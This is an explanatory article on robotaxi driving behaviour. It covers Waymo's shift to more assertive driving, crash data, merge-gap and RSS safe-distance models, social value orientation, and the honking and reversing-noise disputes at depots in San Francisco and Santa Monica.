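The behaviour that Riggs and Schreiber saw is different, because in both cases the car had already stopped for the pedestrian. At a walking pace of 1.2 metres a second, a person takes about three seconds to cross each lane. On a four-lane road, a car that moves once the pedestrian has left its half of the road starts about six seconds sooner than one that waits until they reach the kerb. Human drivers often do this, and the risk is small if the person keeps walking away, but larger if they drop something and turn back or if a child is following them. SFist describes the rolling start as technically against the rules.

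SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (March 2026) observed that Waymo's cars had grown more aggressive but were still very cautious at crosswalks with pedestrians nearby. In the attack the article describes, the car's caution was the problem. A man stood near a Waymo, punching its windows and screaming at the passengers for about six minutes, and the car stayed where it was until he moved far enough away. Pushing past him might have got the passengers out, but it would have put him and the onlookers at risk. Software that allowed this could also endanger any pedestrian who was slow to cross.

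### Does assertive driving make the cars safer?

Margines' claim is plausible because a car that stops without an obvious reason can cause a crash. The most detailed public look at this is Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. It covers the 78 crashes of driverless Waymos, reported by Waymo to NHTSA between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026, that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. The cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

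In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| In a line of stopped cars hit at high speed | 1 |

In 12 of the other 30, another vehicle struck a stopped Waymo from a different direction. In 12 more, another vehicle or a bicycle ran into a moving Waymo. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the last four, fault was mixed or unclear, according to the review.

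The mistakes that the review attributes to Waymo mostly came from excessive caution. One car that wasn't cleared for freeways ended up on one and stopped in the lane, and two other vehicles collided when one tried to get around it. Another Waymo braked for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and someone hit the Waymo from behind. In Palo Alto, a Waymo stopped inside a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was entering against a red light, and the cyclist rode into its side. The review suggests that they might not have collided if the Waymo had kept moving.

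Only one crash clearly raises the opposite concern. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child near a primary school during the morning drop-off. The car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, which Waymo says is better than a human driver could have managed. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. A careful driver might have seen the parents and children arriving and slowed down before anyone ran out.

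The review offers little support for Waymo's critics. The cars had already become more assertive by then, but the serious crashes didn't show a pattern of Waymos forcing their way into people. The review also supports the new style less than it first appears to. Half of the rear-end crashes happened at stop signs and traffic lights, where a more assertive Waymo would still have had to stop. Six happened while the Waymo was yielding. Driving on might have prevented those crashes, but it would have endangered the person the Waymo was yielding to. The clearest mistakes were about where the car stopped and for how long, which Waymo could correct without making its cars quicker to go at junctions.

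Custom can also be a poor guide to where to stop. One Waymo was standing in a "no stopping" zone when another vehicle hit it. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar, told Understanding AI that one could ask either whether stopping there was legal or "would a taxi stop here?"

The earlier, more passive Waymos weren't unusually likely to be struck from behind, either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, studied crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. It found that other vehicles rear-ended automated cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Automated cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. The gap between those figures could mean that hesitant driving caused some collisions, but it could also exist because a car has much less control over the driver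 behind it than over its own driving.

Crash reports also leave out most of the near misses and hard braking that assertive driving might cause. The Los Angeles Times columnist was riding in a Waymo in Venice in 2026 when it nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left, which annoyed the drivers around it. She called it "a real jerk move", but safety statistics would not include it because nobody was hurt.

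### Why the fleet's totals can't settle it

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Its newest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

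Independent research also found a safety advantage over human drivers, though a smaller one. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while the rate in a small Austin sample was 4% higher, according to Carrier Management (2026). The IIHS study ended in December 2024, before the reports of more assertive driving, so it mainly reflects the older style.

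The 35% for San Francisco is not comparable with Waymo's current figure of 90% for injury crashes in the city, because the studies count different kinds of crash and use different benchmarks. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that assertiveness helped.

Waymo's own successive totals are easier to compare:

| Data through | Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag | Any injury |
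|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The first two rows come from Waymo's update on its 2025 data and from Waymo (2026). If the human benchmark stayed about the same, injury crashes must have been about 81% to 83% below it over the miles added in the first half of 2026, so there is no sign of a large deterioration. More than half of all the miles came after September 2025, when the total was 127 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

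A moderate rise in Waymo's injury crash rate would be hard to notice in a comparison with human drivers. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. If the new style raised Waymo's rate by a fifth, to 0.80, the company could still report 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would reassure almost any reader. But there would be 13 more injury crashes per 100 million miles. Likewise, a style that prevented 13 injury crashes over that distance would barely improve that percentage.

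Waymo says that it pools the miles driven on different software releases because splitting them makes the statistics less reliable. This is reasonable, since 100 million miles at the current rate would produce about 67 injury crashes, and chance alone could easily move that number by eight in either direction. If one period had 67 crashes and the next had 80, nobody could be confident that the software caused the increase.

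Too much else changed at the same time, as Waymo added cities and updated the rest of its software along with the driving style. The shift has no clear starting date, since Ludwick described a strategy the company had been following for a while. The published comparison covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the freeway incidents that preceded California's ban in November 2026.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, which is the wrong benchmark for judging its more assertive driving style. Many human drivers are tired, drunk or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi can easily beat their average while being too timid or too pushy. Judging the new style requires a comparison with the same robotaxi driving the old way.

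Waymo could test the effects of more assertive driving better than anyone else. It could run two versions of the software in the same neighbourhoods and at the same times, assign cars to them at random, and use its sensors to record how often other drivers brake hard or pedestrians step back. Those events are far more common than injuries, so the trial would need fewer miles. It should also measure how long the cars hold up traffic, since reducing those delays was the reason for the change. In May 2026, a reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) was still complaining about Waymos that froze at minor obstacles and caused traffic jams.

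## Merging and the size of an acceptable gap

A car that joins a busy lane takes up road that another driver was about to use, as the Waymo turning left in Venice did. Suppose traffic on a main road is moving at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and each driver stays two seconds, or 30 metres, behind the car in front. A robotaxi five metres long merges into the middle of one of these gaps, leaving 12.5 metres in front of it and 12.5 behind. Once everyone is back to a two-second gap, the driver behind the robotaxi has dropped back 35 metres and lost 2.3 seconds. The drivers further back lose the same amount of time, until a larger gap in the queue absorbs the delay.

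A robotaxi that merges into a small gap delays the driver behind about as much as one that merges into a large gap, but it makes that driver brake much harder. In an invented example, the robotaxi pulls out at 10 metres a second and holds that speed. The driver behind is travelling at 15 metres a second, takes one second to react and wants to stay at least 10 metres back. If the robotaxi pulls out 30 metres ahead, the driver can brake gently, at 0.8 metres per second squared (m/s²). At 20 metres, the driver needs 2.5 m/s², which everyone in the car will feel. At 17.5 metres, the driver needs 5 m/s², which is hard braking. The same relationship holds for any merge into moving traffic, so a developer who sets the smallest gap a car will enter also decides how hard that car may make other drivers brake.

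### Waiting for a gap that nobody has to adjust to

Gap acceptance is the rule a driver or program uses to decide whether a space in traffic is large enough to enter. Traffic engineers usually express it as a critical gap, the shortest time between two passing vehicles that a driver will accept. *Gap Acceptance*, a wiki page for the traffic simulator SwashSim, lists the usual simplifications. Models generally treat drivers as consistent and alike, although studies have found that thresholds differ between drivers and often change over time for the same driver. Models also typically assume that vehicles joining the main road don't affect the drivers already on it.

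That last assumption is harmless on a quiet road. But if a developer made it a rule for a robotaxi, the car would wait for a gap that let it merge without anyone adjusting. In the example above, the robotaxi would need 30 metres in front, 30 behind and 5 for itself, a total of 65 metres, or 4.3 seconds. No gap that long appears in a lane where drivers follow each other two seconds apart, so the car would sit at the end of the ramp until traffic thinned out or somebody let it in.

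Waiting also makes the merge harder. A car that accelerates from a stop at 2 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds to match traffic moving at 15 m/s, and the driver behind gains 56 metres on it in that time. While the car waits, others queue behind it on the ramp.

People manage to merge because they don't treat the gap as fixed. *Modeling Gap Acceptance at Freeway Merges* (Lee, 2006), an MIT thesis on congested freeways, sorts merges into normal, cooperative and forced ones. Broadly, the space already exists in a normal merge, the driver behind opens it in a cooperative merge, and the joining driver opens it by moving in in a forced merge. Lee fitted all three with a single function for the critical gap, which changes with the circumstances. A robotaxi that merges in heavy traffic has to rely on cooperative merges or attempt forced ones, and its developer has to decide how much it may expect other drivers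 to give way.

### Mobileye's formula for a safe distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published the most explicit attempt by a developer to settle this. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are meant to turn the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, into mathematics that a computer can check. Two of the five basic rules are not to hit anyone from behind and not to cut in recklessly. A third is that "right-of-way is given, not taken".

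They wanted the car to make reasonable assumptions about the worst that other drivers might do, and to keep enough distance to cope with it. They rejected the idea that a careful car should never affect anyone else, because a car that changed lanes only when others could continue "uninterrupted" would, in their view, be over-cautious in most societies and would block traffic.

The formula for following another car shows how this works. It covers the case where the car in front suddenly brakes hard, and the car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment. With simpler symbols than the paper's, the minimum safe distance d is:

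d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

- v is the speed of the rear car.
- u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that response time.
- b is the least the rear car will brake after responding.
- B is the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The fourth is the front car's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car moves forward while it brakes. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

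In the table, two cars are travelling at 15 metres a second. The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² before it responds, and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². Only the rear car's assumed response time and braking vary. The values are illustrative and don't come from Mobileye's software.

| Response time | Rear car's braking | Travelled before braking | Braking distance | Front car's stopping distance | Minimum distance |
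|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 16 m | 36.1 m | 14.1 m | 38 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 7.8 m | 32 m | 14.1 m | 26 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 7.8 m | 21.3 m | 14.1 m | 15 m |

The formula and the speeds are the same in each row, so the required distance falls by more than half only because the assumptions about the rear car change. Whoever chooses those assumptions therefore decides what counts as safe.

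A merging robotaxi has to apply the formula twice, once to the car ahead and once to the car behind. The robotaxi follows the car ahead, and its developer knows the robotaxi's brakes and reaction time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a robotic car usually responds faster and can brake more effectively than a person, so the last row may be fair. For the car behind, the developer has to guess how alert the driver is and how hard they will brake.

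A wrong guess can be very dangerous. Suppose the robotaxi merges 15 metres ahead of a driver who fits the first row, then has to brake at 8 m/s² for something in the road. In the formula's worst case, the driver behind hits it at about 49 km/h. Such an emergency straight after a merge is rare, which is the main argument for accepting less than 38 metres. But the driver behind and the robotaxi's passenger bear the risk of a gap that neither of them chose.

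The cautious assumptions are also impractical. The robotaxi needs a gap of 58 metres (15 in front, 5 for the car and 38 behind), almost twice what drivers leave when they keep two seconds apart. Those drivers follow at 30 metres, less than the 38 the first row requires. Even with the boldest assumptions in front and behind, the robotaxi needs 35 metres, so another driver still has to make a little room.

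Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, explaining that if the rear car assumed the front car could brake infinitely hard, it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic couldn't flow normally. In the first row, this assumption would raise the distance from 38 to 52 metres. They conclude that regulators should set reasonable values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. This would at least make the judgement public, but regulators would still have to choose between leaving room to merge and protecting a slow driver.

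Developers can't make the choice by mathematical proof alone. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars obeying RSS don't collide with a car ahead. This rules out mistakes in the reasoning behind the formula. But the guarantee depends on drivers behaving as the model assumes, and someone looking at a phone may take three seconds to respond.

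### Putting a weight on other people's costs

RSS sets a minimum distance, but it doesn't say whether a car should take a gap that is just large enough when doing so delays six people. A developer can handle that with a weight on other people's costs, like the ones in a cost function. Psychologists have a measure of this kind called social value orientation, which describes how much a person cares about someone else's reward compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving. They express it as an angle φ and calculate the value of an action as:

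value = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

A driver at 0° is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and counts their own reward and the other person's equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only the other person's. A driver at −45° is competitive and treats the other person's loss as a gain.

Suppose the robotaxi on the ramp would save 10 seconds by merging now instead of waiting for a gap to open naturally, while each driver behind would lose 2.3 seconds. If the developer adds up the losses of everyone behind, a car set to 45° merges in front of up to four drivers but waits if there are five, because together they would lose more time than it saves. At 30° it merges in front of up to seven. At 0° it merges however many there are, and at 90° it always waits. The angle therefore sets how many seconds the car will make other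 people lose to save one second of its own, which is easier to debate than a page of separate weights.

Schwarting and colleagues tested how well the idea describes human drivers, using recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. Their program tried different angles for each driver, predicted a path for each angle, and kept the angle whose path best matched what the driver actually did. They compared the prediction errors with those of a simple model in which each driver plans around the others as if they were moving obstacles:

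| Model of the drivers | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Drivers respond to each other, all egoistic | 5% |
| Each driver has the best fixed angle | 18% |
| The program updates each driver's angle continuously | 25% |

Most of the improvement came from the angle. In one merge, the driver in the main lane first refused to make room, and the program estimated an egoistic angle. A few seconds later that driver dropped back and the estimate became more prosocial, then egoistic again once the other car had merged. This suggests that the angle describes a driver's current behavior more than their character. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the others (P < 0.002).

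These results are good evidence that a car can predict people better if it estimates how considerate they are being. They don't show which angle the car itself should have. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable, but also that the car could become more competitive when it merges, as people do. Copying the human average for merging would be a mistake if that average were negative, because the car would then prefer a merge that delays someone over an equally quick one that doesn't. An angle between 0° and 45° produces fairly bold merging without that preference. Schwarting and colleagues also mention letting the user set the angle, which would let a passenger decide how much weight the car gives to other people's time.

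Other researchers have built the angle into the reward that trains a driving program, as in *RACE-SM* (2024), a controller for joining a motorway. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that an angle between pure egoism and pure altruism gives the best result for traffic as a whole, though "best" depends on which rewards the researchers chose to add up. In *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, egoistic cars in moderate and heavy traffic had better mobility than altruistic ones but worse safety, so a developer still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

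Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, object to using such angles to judge how ethical a driver is, since someone in a hurry for a good reason may look selfish. They would instead count how often a driver violates other people's right of way. This is a more practical way to judge a robotaxi, because people outside the company could count violations from video but would need a model to estimate an angle. They have tested their system only in simulation.

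### Competitive turns at a Shanghai junction

In *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023) checked whether more assertive drivers leave less room for error when turning left across oncoming traffic, which poses much the same problem as merging. They filmed a junction in Shanghai during one afternoon rush hour and picked out 613 encounters between a turning car and an oncoming one. They then estimated how competitive each driver was, using an angle like the one above, except that it weighs a driver's own progress against the shared benefit of avoiding a conflict.

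The safety margin was the time between the first car leaving the place where the paths cross and the second car reaching it. Among drivers who turned ahead of the oncoming car, this margin did not differ significantly between competitive and cooperative turns (p > 0.2).

The likely explanation is that drivers turn competitively when they have more time to spare. Drivers who turned cooperatively started with an expected margin of 2.8 seconds on average, while those who turned competitively started with 3.5 seconds and used some of it up. The evidence for this difference is weaker than Zhao and colleagues imply. They call it statistically significant at p = 0.07, but most researchers would require p < 0.05.

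In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, a competitive turn that began with a margin of 2.5 seconds ended in a crash, while a cooperative turn from the same position didn't. When the margin began at 3.5 seconds, both styles were safe. The competitive car left a shorter gap but made about the same progress as the cooperative one. The researchers think people drive this way to show the other driver clearly that they won't yield, and the simulations fit that explanation.

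The study therefore gives some support to assertive driving in positions that are already fairly safe, but none to forcing a way into a tight gap. It covered only one junction on one afternoon, so it is weak evidence for any general rule. There may also be a difference that the study failed to find, and even an accurate average could hide a few very close calls.

Zhao and colleagues also compared several planning programs at a simulated left turn. One treated oncoming cars as moving obstacles. It let all five cars in a line go past, and in endless traffic it crossed only at a large gap. Another estimated how cooperative each driver was and drove more assertively when it predicted the driver would yield. It got through narrower gaps but sometimes crashed, because its predictions of the other car's path didn't properly account for the effect of its own movements. A third, which planned both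 cars' movements together, used the same assertive strategy more safely. A developer who lowers the gap threshold without improving the car's predictions may end up with something like the second program.

### Assertive driving as a permission

Another approach is to state in formal logic what an assertive car may do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) restates part of RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. In this system, a car ought to do something if all of its best available actions guarantee it. The car is permitted to do something if it has no obligation to refrain from it.

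They took Mobileye's complaint about over-cautious lane changes and made it a sixth rule, which isn't among the original five. In words, the rule is:

If the car wants to change lanes, it has permission not to hold back until another driver grants it the right of way.

This permits a car to merge without a perfect gap but does not require it to. A car that merges must still meet its other obligations, including the one against cutting in recklessly. The distinction between a permission and a duty matters to a regulator because a permission protects a developer from the complaint that its car should have waited for a perfect gap, but does not help the people queuing on the ramp behind a car that waits anyway. Waymo's reason for more assertive driving, that passive cars disrupt traffic, would support something closer to a duty.

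The new rule seems to conflict with Mobileye's principle that drivers may be given the right of way but may not take it. The two are compatible if the car may request space but not force its way in, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe assertive driving as trying to obtain the right of way politely. A robotaxi could signal early, match the speed of the traffic and edge towards the lane line, then move in only if the driver behind eases off. It should act decisively either way, since Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a car hesitating between yielding and passing can confuse others and cause crashes or jams.

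The logic makes the rule's structure clear but does not settle the hardest parts. It uses the term "reckless" without defining it, so a developer would still need a distance or a braking limit, such as those in the RSS table. Which actions count as best also depends on the value someone assigns to each possible outcome.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also identified a gap in RSS that affects merging. An RSS car checks its distance to each other car separately, and under the rules it isn't responsible for collisions between two other cars. A robotaxi could change lanes suddenly, cause a driver to overreact and hit someone else, and still have followed the rules. They argue that if a car could avoid bringing about such a crash and doesn't, it has in effect brought it about. Their proof covers only crashes that the car's action guarantees, while a bad merge usually just makes a crash more likely. The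 objection is still a good one, because the driver behind a merging car often has another car close behind them.

### Drivers who learn that a car always yields

People can also learn to take advantage of a robotaxi that always yields. Suppose a driver saves three seconds by cutting in front of another car, and would consider a crash as bad as losing ten hours. If the other car fails to yield once in 5,000 times, the expected loss from cutting in is 7.2 seconds, which is more than the driver saves. If the other car always yields, the driver saves three seconds every time at no risk. The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car that is certain to stop.

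A developer can't restore the deterrent by making the car fail to brake once in 5,000 times, but the car can drive firmly until a collision threatens and still brake whenever one does. It can keep a normal following distance instead of leaving a large space that makes it easy to cut in, and it can go promptly when it has the right of way. Deciding how firm the car should be is again a choice about gap size, except that the robotaxi is now behind the merging car.

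Zhao and colleagues mention the worry that people may gradually start to "bully" cooperative automated cars, which they trace to a 2018 paper by Adam Millard-Ball on pedestrians and cities. Schwarting and colleagues likewise write that conservative driving leaves automated cars vulnerable to aggressive drivers. Both claims are arguments rather than measurements. The San Francisco incidents are suggestive but ambiguous. Drivers who went ahead of the older, more passive Waymos at four-way stops may have thought the cars were letting them go first. The man who trapped a Waymo's passengers benefited from its caution, but he wasn't trying to save time.

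Drivers may also exploit robotaxis less than the simple calculation predicts. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial, and many of them would presumably let a robotaxi in without any threat of a crash. In the Shanghai recordings, Zhao and colleagues found that two drivers in the same encounter were rarely both strongly competitive. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* reports that courteous vehicles can benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. This is the weakest of the three findings, because the simulated vehicles follow fixed rules and can't learn to take advantage of anyone.

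Other people's disapproval may matter too. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people delivered pizzas on foot through simulated traffic. The researchers varied the type of vehicle, the urgency of the delivery, and the social pressure on the participant, such as bystanders or the threat of a penalty. In a second part, participants could signal a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. This helps show whether people step out in front of automated cars because they dislike automation or because they think the cars are less likely to hit them. Only the second reason would apply to any car that reliably stops. The experiment can't show how people behave on a real road, where a mistake could kill them, or how their behaviour changes over months of living with the cars.

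Robotaxis can also exploit human drivers. The assertive strategy that Zhao and colleagues tested pushes harder when it identifies the other driver as cooperative. This is reasonable if that driver has slowed down to offer a gap, because taking it promptly saves them both time. But a fleet that learned which drivers usually brake, and pushed in front of them more often, would put most of the burden of merging on the most considerate drivers. A developer could prevent this by having the car respond to a clear offer rather than to its estimate of the driver's character.

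When Waymo explained its more assertive driving in 2025, it did not give a minimum gap for merging or a limit on how hard a Waymo may make the driver behind it brake. The braking limit would be more useful to that driver than a description of the car's style.

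## When a robotaxi should honk

A driver who can't get into a gap by edging towards it can honk to ask for one. But California requires horns to be audible from at least 200 feet away, according to Sun News, a local newspaper. A honk meant for one driver therefore reaches everyone across nearly three acres, including people asleep in their homes. Robotaxi developers have to decide which reasons for honking justify disturbing so many people.

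### The horn in law and in habit

Section 27001 of California's vehicle code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, requires drivers to sound the horn when reasonably necessary for safe operation and prohibits any other use except as a theft alarm. A robotaxi that never honked would break the law whenever safety called for a warning, so developers have to decide when it should honk.

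Drivers also honk out of impatience, to greet a friend, or to support a roadside protest. The California rule forbids all three. A federal appeals court has held that the First Amendment doesn't protect expressive honking, according to *Ninth Circuit Says Expressive Honking Not Protected by First Amendment*, a post on the legal humour blog Lowering the Bar.

It is less clear whether a driver may honk to tell the person in front that the light is green. Fortune (2016) gave "stop texting the light is green" as an example of a useful warning beep. The Sun News columnist argued that not moving at a green light seems unsafe, so a "friendly toot" is probably appropriate after several seconds. This stretches the law, since a car stopped at a green light mostly just delays other people. Still, few drivers would mind a short toot, and a silent robotaxi would hold up everyone behind it until the driver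 ahead looked up.

A developer that wants its cars to honk at drivers who don't move when the light turns green has to set how many seconds the cars wait first. If each of Waymo's nearly 4,000 cars honked at one distracted driver a day (an invented rate), people living near junctions would put up with nearly 4,000 more honks a day in total.

### How Google taught its cars to honk

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project, which explained its approach to honking in a monthly report released on 1 June 2016. Waymo has since reposted the report as *Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016). Google wanted its cars to honk "like a patient, seasoned driver", and only when honking made driving safer for everyone. Its examples were a driver swerving into the car's lane and one backing out of a blind driveway. The report didn't mention honking at green lights, as a greeting or out of impatience,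 so the uses it described were close to the ones California allows.

The engineers first had to teach the software to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones that look similar. For example, a car facing the wrong way might be about to drive down the wrong side of the road or halfway through a three-point turn.

At first, Google played the horn only inside the car, so that a mistaken honk wouldn't confuse anyone outside. The test drivers noted whether each honk was appropriate, and the engineers used their feedback to refine the software. As it improved, Google let the cars honk aloud. It also gave them different sounds for different situations. A car might give two short, quiet pips if another vehicle was slowly reversing towards it. In an emergency, it would give one long, loud honk.

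The test drivers checked every honk against the traffic they could see, which was a careful way to find false alarms. But they judged each honk separately and from inside the car, so they couldn't tell how a hundred honks in one night would sound from a nearby bedroom.

### The San Francisco parking lot

In the summer of 2024, Waymo began using a parking lot at Second and Harrison Streets in San Francisco, where its cars waited and recharged between trips. People in the apartment buildings next door said the cars started honking on 28 July (NewsNation, *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*). The honking continued through the night and seemed to peak at about 4 a.m. (Ars Technica, *Self-driving Waymo cars keep SF residents awake all night*, 2024). One neighbour said it had woken him more times in two weeks than he had been woken in the previous 20 years (IBTimes UK, *Driverless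 Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces*).

Waymo blamed the honking on software meant to prevent low-speed crashes, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024). The cars honked when another vehicle came too close while reversing towards them. This rule is sensible on a street, because a person backing out of a parking space may not have looked properly, and a honk gives them time to brake. Google's reason for the two quiet pips was very similar.

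In the parking lot, the same rule worked like this:

1. A Waymo arrived and began reversing into a space.
2. The lot was crowded, so it came close to another Waymo.
3. The second Waymo detected a vehicle reversing towards it and honked.
4. The honk did little good, because the reversing car had no distracted driver to alert and its own sensors already covered the space behind it.
5. More cars arrived and had to manoeuvre around each other, which set off more horns. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* described the result as chain reactions.

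If 60 cars arrived in a night and each backed up close to two others (these numbers are also invented), the neighbours would hear 120 honks, even though every car was working as programmed.

The engineers wanted to warn people who were about to hit the car without noticing it, so they programmed the car to honk when a vehicle reversed too close. On a street, such a vehicle usually has a driver who hasn't noticed the car. In Waymo's own lot this was almost never the case, because most of the reversing vehicles were other Waymos. The rule, as Waymo described it, also ignored the time of night and how many people lived nearby. An engineer who used a cost function instead could have made the same mistake by not including the disturbance to neighbours.

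California's legal test would have given a better result here than Waymo's rule, whether or not the test applies in a private lot. Under that test, a honk must be reasonably necessary for safe operation, and honking at a car that has already detected the danger is not.

Google's own test method could also have revealed the problem. Waymo could have played the horns only inside the cars for one night in the lot and counted how often they went off.

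### Whether the update worked

Waymo first said that its cars "may briefly honk" while navigating its parking lots and that it was working on a fix, according to The Drive. On 13 August, 16 days after the honking began, it said it had updated the software. In a statement quoted by The Independent, Waymo said that the honking feature had been "working great in the city", but that it hadn't expected the cars to honk so often in its own lots.

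The announcement said the update should keep the noise down but didn't explain how. Waymo could have turned the feature off inside its lots, or programmed its cars not to honk at each other. The second option would be safer for any staff who drive there, because a Waymo would still honk if they backed towards it.

The first attempts to stop the honking didn't fully work. The cars honked again on the night of the announcement, according to Newser, and NewsNation reported that the problem continued after at least two updates. But The Independent watched a livestream of the lot on a Wednesday morning and saw scores of Waymos moving around each other without mass honking. Dexerto's *Glitched self-driving robotaxis wreak havoc on residents with “distracting” 4 AM honking* also found the later livestreams quieter. The honking seems to have died down within days or weeks. When IBTimes UK retold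 the story in November 2026, it warned readers that this was not a new incident.

Sophia Tung, a software engineer who could barely sleep because of the noise, had pointed a webcam at the lot and livestreamed the video. This let journalists check Waymo's claim instead of relying on the company's or the neighbours' accounts.

### Reversing sounds in Santa Monica

Waymo's neighbours in Santa Monica, California, have complained mainly about reversing beepers. The software decides each time whether to honk, but a reversing sound comes on whenever the car is in reverse, and federal law requires electric cars to make one.

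NHTSA (2016) introduced the requirement to reduce crashes with pedestrians, especially people who are blind or visually impaired and may not hear a quiet electric car coming. Under the standard, as published by govinfo, a car in reverse "must emit a sound" that reaches a minimum level in several frequency bands. The clause on reversing doesn't require a beep, so manufacturers have some choice over the sound. Google's 2016 prototype, for example, hummed at a pitch that rose as it accelerated. A Los Angeles Times report quoted in Fox Business' *California residents enraged by driverless cars* attributed the beeping to a state regulation, but the federal standard is enough to explain why the cars make a noise.

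Waymo charges, cleans and services 56 cars at two lots on Broadway in Santa Monica, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo's noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026). Voltera Power, a charging company, runs the lots. They opened in November 2024 according to Hall's *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (2026), but in January 2025 according to Newser's *Protesting Residents Resort to 'Stacking the Waymos'* (2025), which also reports that Waymo told neither the city nor the neighbours. The cars beep as they back into and out of their spaces and manoeuvre around each other.

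ABC7's *Change.org petition calls on Waymo to cut down noise* (2025) reported that a resident started a petition in May 2025 that called the beeping "an incessant disturbance". The city replied that it had no jurisdiction over Waymo's operations and that federal rules required the cars to beep, according to KTLA. Waymo said it had planted trees and other foliage to block the sound, and that city staff had found no violation of the local noise limits. Some residents began standing in the cars' way.

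That summer, Waymo turned down the reversing sound inside its secured depots "in consultation with federal regulators", according to *Waymo reduces noise inside local storage depots* (Hall, 2025). It left the sound unchanged on public streets. This was a reasonable compromise because members of the public don't walk through secured depots. It also showed that Waymo had been able to make the cars quieter, even though the law required them to make a sound.

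It didn't end the dispute, which was also about humming, flashing lights, traffic, and workers talking late at night. In November 2025, the city council voted 6–0 to declare the lots a public nuisance and order them to close overnight. Waymo kept them open and sued the city on 17 December, and the city countersued a week later. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that Waymo relied partly on a state law that limits local obstacles to electric-car charging. Waymo also said that one resident had deliberately caused about 15% of the reported congestion, and that it had updated its software to turn off vehicle lights during charging and reduce queues.

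On 27 July 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips ordered Waymo to stop using the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. He rejected Waymo's argument that noise below the city's decibel limits couldn't be a nuisance. This makes sense, because a beep quiet enough to be legal can still keep someone awake if it goes on all night. He accepted that both sides had tried to reduce the disturbance, but wrote that their efforts hadn't been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance", according to Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026).

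In early August, Phillips refused to suspend his order while Waymo appealed (MyNewsLA, *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging*, 2026). A week later, the Court of Appeal paused it temporarily (City of Santa Monica, *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction pending challenge*, 2026). By mid-September 2026, the court had extended the pause until it decides the appeal, so Waymo could use the lots all night. The court order Hall quotes only suspends the judge's ruling, although he describes it as overturning the ruling. At that point, no court had made a final decision on whether the lots were a nuisance.

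### Costs for people who weren't on the road

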